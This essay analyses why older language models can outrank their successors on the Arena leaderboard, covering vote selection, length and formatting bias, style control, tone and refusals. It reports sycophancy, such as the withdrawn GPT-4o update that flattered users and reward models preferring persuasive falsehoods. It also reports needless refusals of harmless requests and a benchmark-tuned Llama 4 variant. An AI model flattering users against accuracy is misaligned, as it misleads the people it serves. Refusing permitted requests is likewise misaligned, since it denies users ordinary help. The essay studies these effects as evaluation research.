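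Singh and colleagues trained three versions of one model with different amounts of Arena data. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, the version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the version trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena replied, fairly, that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and so cannot show a gain among human voters. Prompts do recur on Arena, though, and 7.3% of those sent to Cohere's models in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. If training on such data does win human votes, it does so because people like the answers more, so an older model could keep a lead gained this way even with perfect sampling.

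### When the model behind a name changes

Arena gives each model name a score, but the model behind a name can change. Suppose a model has a strength of 1500 for its first 10,000 votes, and the developer then replaces it with a cheaper version of strength 1460 under the same name. After another 10,000 votes, the score for that name will be about 1480. A successor with a strength of 1470 will rank below it, even though the successor is better than the version people now get.

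In a documented mix-up in 2023, one GPT-4 entry collected votes for two versions of the model. Llama 4 involved a different kind of mismatch, because Meta tested one version on Arena and released another. Willison (2025) quoted Arena's April 2025 promise to update its policies to prevent a recurrence. He also noted that OpenAI announced a GPT-4o update in a single tweet. The updated version had its own dated entry on Arena.

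Arena now also lists some models separately by host, as it did in 2025 with the image generator Seedream 4. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, using only votes from July 1 onward. The announcement gave no reason, but a leaderboard would do this if earlier votes no longer represented the model. The recalculation did not apply to the text ranking.

### What Arena has changed

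After *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared, Arena planned to label a score provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. The label would stay until the model had 2,000 new votes after its release. In September 2025, Arena introduced a broader "preliminary" tag for any model it had tested anonymously before release, which stays until the model has enough new votes.

This warns readers about the scores most likely to contain a selection effect but does not correct them. If ten identical variants each had 2,000 votes, the highest-scoring one would start about 12 points too high. After 2,000 new votes, it would still be about 6 points too high unless Arena dropped the earlier votes.

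The day before it introduced the tag, Arena began removing votes from people who seemed to vote arbitrarily. Random votes usually shrink the gaps between models. If one vote in ten is a coin toss, a true 100-point lead will look like about 90. The order stays the same on average, but a smaller gap is easier to reverse by chance. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. A filter could matter more to an inversion if careless voters were common while one model was on the site and rare while the other was. In January 2026, Arena made its filters more consistent across all votes and reported minimal changes to the rankings.

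The votes from ordinary chats needed a different correction, because they favor the left-hand answer and the developer behind the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit, which in outline works like this:

effective lead of A over B = R_A − R_B + p × D + g × (S_A − S_B)

Here A is the model on the left. D is 1 if the battle came from an ordinary chat and 0 otherwise. S is 1 for a model that shares a developer with the earlier replies and 0 otherwise. Arena estimates p, g and the ratings together from the votes. If the left position were worth 10 points and a shared developer 15, a model with both advantages would win about 54% of battles against an equal opponent. The fit would attribute the extra wins to the two biases and still give the models equal ratings.

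When two Claude models are compared in a chat that began with Claude, both get the same-developer advantage, so it cancels out. Against other opponents, a single value of g removes only the average advantage. If users who started with Claude were especially loyal to it, some of that loyalty would still raise Claude's scores. But it would tend to help successive Claude models alike, so it is a weak explanation for an older one beating a newer one.

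A model taken off the site before March 2026 has none of these votes on longer, harder requests, while a newer model may have many. The two bias terms do not correct for this difference in requests.

### Which inversions these causes can explain

Several of the inversions in the previous section could easily be due to chance, including the small leads of Claude Fable 5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Sol over later versions. Retirement could explain the order of the early Claude models, but nobody can check this without new battles.

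Procedure probably explains part of some larger gaps. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o leads the August version by 19 points, with a margin of about 9 either way. The mixture of languages was changing that year, so old votes may have contributed to the gap. The lead of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 is harder to explain this way because it persisted in LMSYS's retest.

Changes in what users ask are even less likely to explain why GPT-5.1 ranks above the newer GPT-5.2. Arena added their High versions to the text ranking less than a month apart, in November and December 2025, and GPT-5.1's lead of 25 points is more than three times the margin of error.

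Claude Opus 4.6 leads the newer Opus 4.8 by 28 points, and procedure could account for only part of that. A confidence interval as narrow as Opus 4.6's takes nearly 30,000 votes. With that many votes, even if the model had been picked as the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the selection would inflate its score by only 1 or 2 points. Chen and colleagues' data could not rule out a drift of about 20 points a year, which would come to 7 points over the four months between the two models. Subtracting both effects leaves about 20 points, against a margin of error of about 6. Removing a few odd votes would not close the gap either. A model with 20,000 votes would need about 800 losses removed, all of them big upsets.

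The Gemini Flash results also make a general disadvantage for new models unlikely. It is harder for outsiders to rule out that Anthropic changed the model it serves as Opus 4.6, but there is no documented sign that it did. The most likely explanation is that voters did prefer Opus 4.6's answers.

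## Answer length and formatting

Voters can see an answer's length, headings and lists before they read it. Checking whether it is correct takes longer, and voters don't always know enough to do it. Suppose someone asks how to descale a kettle. A newer model replies with three correct sentences. An older one gives the same advice under a heading, as six numbered steps, with a line on why vinegar works. Many voters will choose the older model's answer, and it isn't obvious that they are wrong to. A developer that makes its next model more concise can therefore lose places on Arena, even if the new model is at least as capable as the old one.

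### How closely votes follow length

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) suggests how large the effect is on another preference leaderboard. Scale's chat application occasionally asks users to compare the model they are talking to with a rival. An answer won 20% of these comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) shorter than the other answer, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Stronger models may also write more, so length alone probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But when Scale AI adjusted the scores for length, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both tend to write long answers, fell from first place to fourth and from fifth to tenth, respectively.

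Formatting also affected rankings. Chat websites display headings, bold text and lists when a model writes them in Markdown, a simple set of typed symbols. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often answered in plain text instead, and they tended to rank lower. Adjusting for Markdown alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth, but it returned to ninth when Scale also adjusted for length and loading time. A developer could cause a similar drop by releasing a successor that knows the same things but uses less Markdown.

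Users also favored answers that took longer to load. Scale guessed that people associate a longer wait with more careful work, but acknowledged that something it hadn't measured could be responsible.

### How style control works

Arena's correction for these effects is called style control, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced it in August 2024. For both answers in a battle, the method counts the tokens, the Markdown headers, the pieces of bold text and the lists. It then turns each count into a relative difference:

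d = (count_A − count_B) / (count_A + count_B)

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the lengths makes a 20-token difference matter more between short answers than between long ones. For example, d is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. The formula is cruder for formatting, because when only one answer has headers, d is 1 whether it has one header or ten.

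Next, the method rescales each d so that one unit equals one standard deviation, roughly the typical size of that difference across all battles. With z for the rescaled values, the Bradley-Terry model becomes:

effective lead of A over B = R_A − R_B + 174 × (c₁ × z_length + c₂ × z_headers + c₃ × z_bold + c₄ × z_lists)

The coefficients c₁ to c₄, estimated together with the ratings, measure how strongly each feature predicts votes. They are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. Multiplying them by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts them into Arena points.

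The fit can separate a model's strength from the length of its answers because length varies between battles. If Old and New meet many times and each does better when it writes more, the fit attributes that pattern to length. The ratings then estimate how the models would do if their answers had the same length and formatting.

LMSYS published the coefficients for all four features together and for formatting without length. The conversions into points are simple arithmetic.

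| Feature | Coefficient, all four features | In points | Coefficient, formatting only | In points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 | 19 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 | 8 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 | 10 |

Length has by far the largest effect. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains 43 points, enough to win 56% of battles between equally good models. Including length shrinks the formatting coefficients by about two-thirds, because answers with many lists and headers also tend to be long.

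### A better model that ranks lower

Suppose Old's answers deserve a score of 1500 for their content and New's deserve 1520. Old's answers are of average length, while New's are typically one standard deviation shorter than its opponents'. Both models format their answers the same way.

Without style control, New loses about 43 points for its brevity and is rated near 1477, 23 points below Old. It wins 47% of its battles against Old. With style control, New is rated 1520, 20 points above Old, so it should win 53% of battles when the two write equally long answers.

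A length difference of slightly less than half a standard deviation would cancel New's 20-point lead. If one standard deviation is a relative difference of 0.3, as between answers of 650 and 350 words, New would lose its lead by writing answers about a quarter shorter than Old's. Developers could easily make a change of that size between two versions.

### What changed in August 2024

Style control noticeably changed the ranking when LMSYS first applied it. The table shows some ranks before and after the change. Models could still share a rank at the time.

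| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

People had become suspicious when GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released in July 2024, reached the top of the ranking alongside much larger models. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined some of its battles, particularly those against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests.

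The ranks fit the first of these observations quite well. Adjusting for length moved GPT-4o-mini down two places, and adjusting for formatting moved it down five. Length has the larger coefficient, but the effect on a model also depends on how far its answers differ from other models' answers. A model that formats almost everything can therefore gain a lot from formatting, even with a small coefficient.

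The two versions of GPT-4o are a more direct test, because the older one ranked above its successor. With style control, the gap between them grew from two places to four. It should have closed if the August version had lost votes only by being shorter or plainer. Ranks are a rough measure, but there is no sign that length or formatting caused this inversion. The older of the two GPT-4 Turbo previews also stayed ahead, moving from 16th to 11th while the newer one moved from 17th to 13th.

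### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta accidentally created the closest thing to an experiment on style in April 2025, when it released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. Its announcement advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put Maverick second, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, first attributed the score to the released model, then added a correction.

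Arena then tested the version that people could download. It ranked 32nd, according to a user's April 11 post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Several older models ranked above it, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Arena also published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version of Llama 4. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. Meta described it as a chat-optimized version and said the company experimented with many variants, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

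The two versions came from Meta at about the same time and shared a name, but they ranked 30 places apart. If Meta had released the experimental version first and the plain one a few months later, the plain one would have looked like a large step backward, even if it answered factual questions just as accurately.

This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of length and formatting, because Meta's tuning also changed the tone of the answers and may have changed their content. Meta tested 27 private models before the release, so selection could account for a few points of the difference. The main ranking probably didn't include style control yet, since a copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face from early 2025 still lists the style-controlled rank in a separate column. A preview of xAI's Grok 3 is third in that column and joint first in the main ranking. Without style control, the experimental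 Maverick would have received the full benefit of its long, formatted answers.

### Why this can't fully explain the lead of Opus 4.6

Style control has since become the default for text. Arena didn't record the date of the switch in its changelog. In August 2025, however, it announced that the search ranking would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit because style affected votes differently in search than in chat. This implies that the text ranking already used style control by then, more than five months before Claude Opus 4.6 joined it.

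Opus 4.6 leads Opus 4.8 by a little over 20 points in the published rankings, after Arena has removed the average effect of length and Markdown. Length could still explain this lead if voters cared more about length in these battles than they do on average. The effect of length would have to be about 63 points per standard deviation, instead of 43, if Opus 4.8's answers were one standard deviation shorter, and about 83 if they were half a standard deviation shorter. These figures use the 2024 coefficient, which may have changed.

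There is also some evidence that length matters less between evenly matched models. LMArena (2025) publicly released 140,000 conversations that it collected between April and July 2025. In an unreviewed analysis of them, Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners from eleven features of the text, such as word count, bold text and number of paragraphs, without using the meaning of the answers. Given one battle that a model won and one that it lost, the prediction favored the win 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

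For battles between models with similar overall win rates, this fell to 58.5%, and the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14, while paragraphs and bullet points became more important. The result suggests that layout has some influence, but 58.5% is too close to guessing to support Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched. Arena's four features don't include paragraph breaks, so a successor that writes in dense blocks of text could lose votes for it even with style control on.

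Style control could also work against a newer model. If Opus 4.8 wrote longer answers than Opus 4.6 and the extra text was useful, style control would take away points that Opus 4.8 had earned. Arena's public dataset can show whether this happened. If the gap between the two models is much smaller without style control, the adjustment is part of the reason Opus 4.6 ranks higher.

### When length carries content

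Whether style control makes the ranking fairer depends on why people vote for longer answers. Longer answers win more often in LMSYS's data, but LMSYS acknowledged that length may not be the cause. For example, a model that writes out its reasoning on a mathematics problem produces a longer answer that is also more likely to be right. Style control would attribute some of the advantage of being right to style. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials to separate the effect of style from that of quality.

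Suppose half of the length effect comes from useful content. Then about 22 of the 43 points a model gains when its answers are one standard deviation longer than average reflect useful content. Its score is about 22 points too high without style control and about 22 points too low with it, so the right score lies between the two. If an older model leads its successor in both rankings, the choice of ranking doesn't matter. If it leads in only one, the correct order depends on how much of the extra length was useful.

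There is a good case for counting formatting as part of an answer's quality. Someone following a recipe or fixing a router has to find their place again after every step, and a numbered list helps with that. A paragraph with the same information may be less useful to them. On this view, voters who prefer the clearer answer are judging correctly, and style control removes something the ranking should measure. The argument is much weaker when the answer to a one-line question has three headings and a summary.

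In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of style by using a language model to rewrite answers with more of one feature, such as length, list formatting or jargon, while trying to keep the content the same. For each of five features, they asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs of answers. They also tested reward models, which developers train on human choices and then use to score answers while training an assistant.

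The reward models preferred the padded answer in about 60% of pairs and the answer with a list in about 90%. They disagreed with the human majority only about 15% of the time on lists, so people evidently liked lists too, but the disagreement was larger on length. On average across the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36).

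This suggests that people like structure for its own sake but don't reward padding in the same way, so some of the length effect on Arena is probably due to content. The evidence is limited, though, because the padded answers could be awkward. In one example, "regular exercise improves cardiovascular health" became a long sentence about "enhanced cardiovascular system functionality". People may have been voting against bad prose rather than length, and a good model can write long answers without bad prose.

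### What happens when developers correct for length

These biases also affect how later models write. If a reward model overvalues long answers, training an assistant with it makes the assistant wordy. The developer may then penalize length in the next version, but this can have side effects, and the shorter answers could lose votes on Arena.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated one such side effect with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. They trained it against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for every 100 tokens:

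reward = reward model's score − λ × (tokens / 100)

They used three values of λ (0, 4 and 8) and repeated each training run four times. With the penalty, answers became shorter, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that it had to answer in its own words. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

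This happens because length and confidence both tend to go with a higher reward. When the penalty lowers the reward for long answers, training can still raise it through confident wording. Lamparth and colleagues also proved that tests on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the problem elsewhere or goes too far. To tell these apart, a developer has to examine what the model writes after training and measure several features at once. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough reported evidence to show that it had worked.

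The demonstration used one small model and one reward model, so large commercial models may respond differently. But it does show how a successor could become more concise and also less pleasant or less reliable, which style control would not detect. An older model might then rank higher for a reason that has little to do with length.

Correcting several biases together seems to work better than correcting one. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test from Arena votes in which style conflicts with the answer people preferred. Five reward models agreed with the human choice only 33% of the time on average, worse than guessing. Correcting a single feature for each dataset raised agreement by 15.7 percentage points, and correcting several raised it by 18.0. Assistants trained with a corrected reward model gave answers with less unnecessary text and flattery, at about the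 same judged quality. The 33% agreement also shows how far a reward model can exaggerate the tastes of the people it learned from, since those people had voted against the style the reward models favored in these battles.

A similar shift could happen on Arena. Once the main ranking adjusts for length and Markdown, a developer that tunes its models for votes gains less from either and relatively more from anything the adjustment leaves out. Arena has experimented with a wider set of features, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds. But confidence, warmth and agreement with the user are much harder to measure than the number of headers.

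## Agreement, warmth and refusals

Suppose someone shows two models her plan to quit a steady job and open a café. One model calls the plan brave and well thought out, and the other points out that the income she expects won't cover the rent. Many people would vote for the first answer, and Arena's style control wouldn't adjust for that if both answers had the same length and layout.

Developers often change how readily a model agrees, how warm it sounds and what it refuses to do. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, all focused on personality and helpfulness. Such changes can move a model up or down the ranking without affecting its ability at mathematics or coding.

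### How much agreement is worth

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found early evidence that people reward it. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the paired answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the crowdworkers' choices from these features.

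Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer won, though truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. An effect of that size would add about 40 points to a model's Arena score if its answers always had the feature and its opponents' answers never did.

For another test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the mistake. The preference model, or reward model, used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood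 higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

These crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves. On Arena, the person who asks the question also votes, so she may have more reason to like hearing that she is right. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Arena's setup by having 530 people from 52 countries talk to four unnamed models side by side and then rank them. GPT-5.4 scored the conversations from 1 to 10 for sycophancy and three other traits.

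Sycophancy raised the odds that a participant ranked a model best (odds ratio 1.18), with length and the other traits held constant. If this ratio is for one point on the ten-point scale, as seems likely, a model one point more sycophantic than an otherwise equal rival should win 54 of 100 battles, a lead of 29 Arena points. Specific, tailored answers had a larger odds ratio, 1.33, so participants weren't simply voting for flattery.

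Two of the four models were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers had trained further on human ratings. This training raised sycophancy by half a point on average, which by the same arithmetic would correspond to about 14 Arena points. The effect on Arena is probably smaller. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to discuss their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing, as well as anything they liked, and such conversations give a model more chances to flatter than requests for code.

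### Agreement in Arena's own votes

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to find Arena battles in which the user had made a claim and to score how far each answer agreed with it. The answer that won the user's vote agreed with the claim more than the losing answer did in 28.4% of 12,759 such battles, less in 19.8% and equally in the rest. The difference of 8.6 percentage points is fairly small.

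Much of this preference is also reasonable, since a model ought to agree with a correct claim. The difference was 14.2 points when the user's claim was factual and correct, but 23.4 points for moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. In Community Alignment, a collection of judgments from five countries designed to study diverse values, the difference on the same kind of invalid claim was −2.3 points. Whether people reward misplaced agreement therefore seems to depend on who judges and what the researchers ask them to do.

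These figures allow a rough estimate of how many rating points a new model would lose by being less agreeable than its predecessor. Suppose the new model gives the less agreeable answer whenever the two models' answers differ in agreement. At the rates above, it would win 41% of those battles and 46% of all battles containing a claim. If a quarter of Arena's battles contain a claim, which is about the lowest share consistent with the sample, it would win 49% overall and lose about 7 rating points. If half do, it would lose about 15.

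The estimate could be too high, since the researchers didn't adjust it for length or quality and some of the agreeable answers may have won because they were better. It could also be too low, because the grader sorts answers into only seven types and could miss differences in flattery that voters notice.

Some kinds of sycophancy hardly affect the ranking. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user replied that the answer didn't seem right. This kind of sycophancy can appear only after the user sends a second message, and *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) reports that about 86% of the conversations in one set of early Arena votes had only one. It may matter more now that Arena also counts battles that begin mid-chat.

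### The GPT-4o update that testers liked

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The version had done well with users, but OpenAI withdrew it later that month. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

According to OpenAI, the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

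Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users. These tests track ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, and the results suggested that people liked the new version. The standard evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the user results over the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It began restoring an earlier version on April 28.

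OpenAI didn't publish how strong the preference was, and its users may have reacted differently from Arena's. Still, choices between two answers were among the measures that had supported release. If both versions had been on Arena, the flattering one might well have ranked above the one OpenAI restored.

### Why a less sycophantic successor can lose votes

A developer can reduce sycophancy by giving user ratings less weight in training or by rewarding the model for correcting mistakes. In the café example, the new version would then warn about the rent, whereas the old one praised the plan. The warning is more useful, but its value only becomes clear months later, while an Arena user votes within minutes and may be annoyed by the warning.

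The new version may also deserve its lower score. A model that has learned to push back may dispute claims that are correct, and voters are right to prefer agreement in those cases. A falling score doesn't show whether the model disputed true claims or false ones, so someone has to check the claims themselves.

A developer can avoid losing some votes by having the model explain its corrections. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, the Claude 2 preference model nearly always rejected a bare correction but usually accepted one with an explanation. This suggests that a newer model could correct people tactfully without losing many votes, at least when its explanations are easy to follow.

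Sycophancy can also return by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge whose grading instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when it was trained with instructions that played these values down. Successive models from one developer may therefore differ in sycophancy even if nobody intended to change it.

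### Warmth and sentiment control

A model can sound warm without agreeing with anything false, and LMArena has measured warmth separately. When it extended style control to emojis and tone in April 2025, it had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the answers by tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive, while ignoring the user's messages.

Very positive answers won 64% of their battles against neutral ones, and positive answers won 59%. Neutral answers beat negative ones but lost 54% of their battles against very negative ones, probably because some users ask a model to insult them and enjoy the result.

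Most of the nearly 100-point lead that a 64% win rate would imply isn't due to tone. Cheerful answers may also be longer or come from stronger models. In the fit that accounts for these differences, length has a coefficient of 0.238, very positive tone 0.029 and neutral tone −0.026. If LMArena scaled these as it did in style control, changing an answer from neutral to very positive would add roughly 10 to 20 points, depending on how common each tone is. Emojis had almost no effect of their own.

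Even this may overstate the effect of tone, because tone can correlate with quality. LMArena's example of a negative answer scolds the user for mentioning that Sally is a girl and also gets the riddle wrong, giving her seven sisters instead of one. Someone could have voted against it for either reason.

Adjusting for tone, emojis, length and formatting together lowered the ranks of xAI's Grok 3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a plainer style, rose noticeably. Arena's default text ranking does not adjust for tone, so a successor with a more reserved tone can still rank lower because of it.

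### GPT-4o against GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed its older models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users complained that GPT-5 was stiff and robotic and said they missed GPT-4o. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI laboratories, tested whether people also preferred GPT-4o when they didn't know which model they were using. It paid 490 people to hold 850 conversations. They wrote prompts meant to bring out a model's personality, such as requests for sensitive advice, venting and casual chat, and avoided science and advanced reasoning. Each person saw answers from both models in random order, labeled them for qualities such as tone and emotional intelligence, and then compared them on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Surge describes the scale as having seven points,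 but its appendix lists eight options.

The evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties. Surge calls this a clear preference, but with 850 conversations the margin of error on the 5-point difference is more than 6 points, so chance could explain it. If the difference were real, it would equal about 17 points on Arena's rating scale.

People who preferred GPT-4o described it as warm and conversational. One evaluator said it felt like talking to a friend who had sensed her mood. Others found the same style excessive and liked GPT-5's practical suggestions and follow-up questions, although these tended to be formulaic. Evaluators noted at least minor problems with sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's answers and 2% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 still did slightly worse overall, despite this improvement on a trait that had embarrassed OpenAI in April.

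The protest was far more lopsided than the blind test. The protesters were a self-selected group reacting to a change they hadn't chosen. They knew which model they had lost, and many had built habits around it, or even something like a friendship. A company has reason to care about this attachment, but it is weak evidence of which answer a stranger would pick. Because Arena's votes are blind, attachment to GPT-4o could affect its score only through users who recognize its style or have come to prefer it.

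### What a refusal costs

Refusals affect a single vote much more than tone does. Pasch labeled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a classifier on them, and used it to sort the answers in 49,938 Arena battles with one prompt and two replies.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
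| Answer with a technical caveat | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Refusal on technical grounds | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

In a technical refusal, the model says it lacks the ability or information to answer, for example because it can't look up today's gold price. Against an ordinary answer, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals 4%. Models that refuse often might be worse in other ways, so Pasch also adjusted for which two models were being compared and for features of the answers such as length. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and raised the chance of losing by 32.

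In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) found a similar dislike of refusals in ordinary chats. The same model sometimes answers a risky request and refuses a nearly identical one, partly by chance, so Kireyev compared what users did after each. In 7 of 13 samples, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points, while the other six showed no clear effect. This is stronger evidence than Pasch's that the refusal itself caused the reaction, but weaker evidence about votes, because people can stop writing for many reasons.

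If ties count as half a win, Pasch's figures imply that ethical refusals lower a model's win rate by 23 to 35 percentage points in the battles where they occur. A model that refuses an additional 5% of all requests compared with its predecessor would therefore lose about 8 to 12 Arena points, and one that refuses an additional 10% would lose about 16 to 24.

In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) analyzed Arena data and found that proprietary models gave better answers than open-source models but refused more often. These refusals let weaker open-source models compete for users with risky requests.

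### Needless and warranted refusals

Voters are right to vote against a model that won't tell a harmless joke or explain a cheat in a video game. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as sexual, violent, hateful or illegal material, and it did not flag 70% of them. Ethical refusals of these unflagged prompts won 7% of their battles and lost 55%. A new version that stops refusing such requests is more useful and should rise in the ranking.

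Refusals of flagged prompts did somewhat better, winning 11% and losing 43%. For prompts flagged as illicit, they won 15% and lost 34%. Voters therefore make some allowance for a good reason to refuse, but still usually prefer the model that complies. The flagging tool is only a rough guide, since it can flag a harmless crime story and miss a politely worded dangerous request. Even so, a developer whose model starts declining more requests for help with crime should expect to lose votes.

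How a model refuses matters too. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals one standard deviation longer than average won 9 percentage points more often, perhaps because they gave reasons or suggested alternatives. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports that giving general information without actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Models rarely did this on their own, and the reward models in the study undervalued it.

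Technical refusals are different because the alternative may be an invented answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an AI persona made up answers to 52% of unanswerable questions, and users accepted more than half of them. A newer model that says it doesn't know could lose to an older one that guesses, especially when the voter doesn't check the answer.

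### Matching the traits to known inversions

Refusals are a popular explanation for the fall from Claude 1 to Claude 2.1, and the penalty for refusing is large enough to make this plausible. If Claude 2.1 had refused 10% more requests than Claude 1, that alone could have lowered its rating by about 20 points. But the link is conjecture, because Pasch gives no refusal rates for individual Claude versions and the size of the fall is unknown. Someone could test it by running Pasch's published classifier on the old votes for each version, and could use the same method to check whether the June 2023 version of GPT-4 refused more than the March version.

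Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the best candidate for a newer model that ranks below an older one because of warmth. It scores about one point below its predecessor, a gap that even a small difference in tone would be enough to reverse, and its rank rose when LMArena adjusted for tone. Warmth probably also contributed to the 30-place gap between the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick, since the experimental version fell under the same adjustment. It might also explain why GPT-5.2 chat ranks above GPT-5.3 chat, but this is a guess based only on how OpenAI intends these models to be used.

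The lead of Claude Opus 4.6 over Opus 4.8 is harder to attribute to any one of these traits. Ethical refusals alone would explain the gap of a little over 20 points only if Opus 4.8 refused roughly one in ten of the requests that Opus 4.6 answers. That seems unlikely, since such refusals made up only 2.7% of the answers in Pasch's data. Agreement alone would probably account for 7 to 15 points at most, even with a very large change in agreement between the two models.

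A cooler tone and more frequent disagreement could together account for the size of the gap. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was much less likely than Opus 4.7 to overlook flaws in its own code, but that doesn't show that it is blunter with users. Testing this explanation would require comparing how Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 respond to the same Arena requests, particularly those where the user is wrong.

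## What people ask

Newer models often improve most on difficult requests, such as proofs or long programs, but Arena's score averages over everything its users ask. If difficult requests are rare, a newer model can be much better at them than its predecessor and still rank below it.

### How the mix can reverse an order

Suppose a newer model wins 65% of its battles against its predecessor on hard prompts but only 45% on easy ones, perhaps because its answers are drier. Its overall result depends on h, the share of hard prompts:

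overall win rate = h × 65% + (1 − h) × 45%

| Share of hard prompts | Newer model's win rate | Its lead in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | −7 |
| 25% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 51% | +7 |
| 37% | 52.4% | +17 |

Both models are the same in every row. The order flips when 25% of prompts are hard because the newer model gains three times as much on a hard prompt (15 percentage points above even) as it loses on an easy one (5 below). The same two models could therefore rank in opposite orders on two leaderboards, or swap places on one as its users change.

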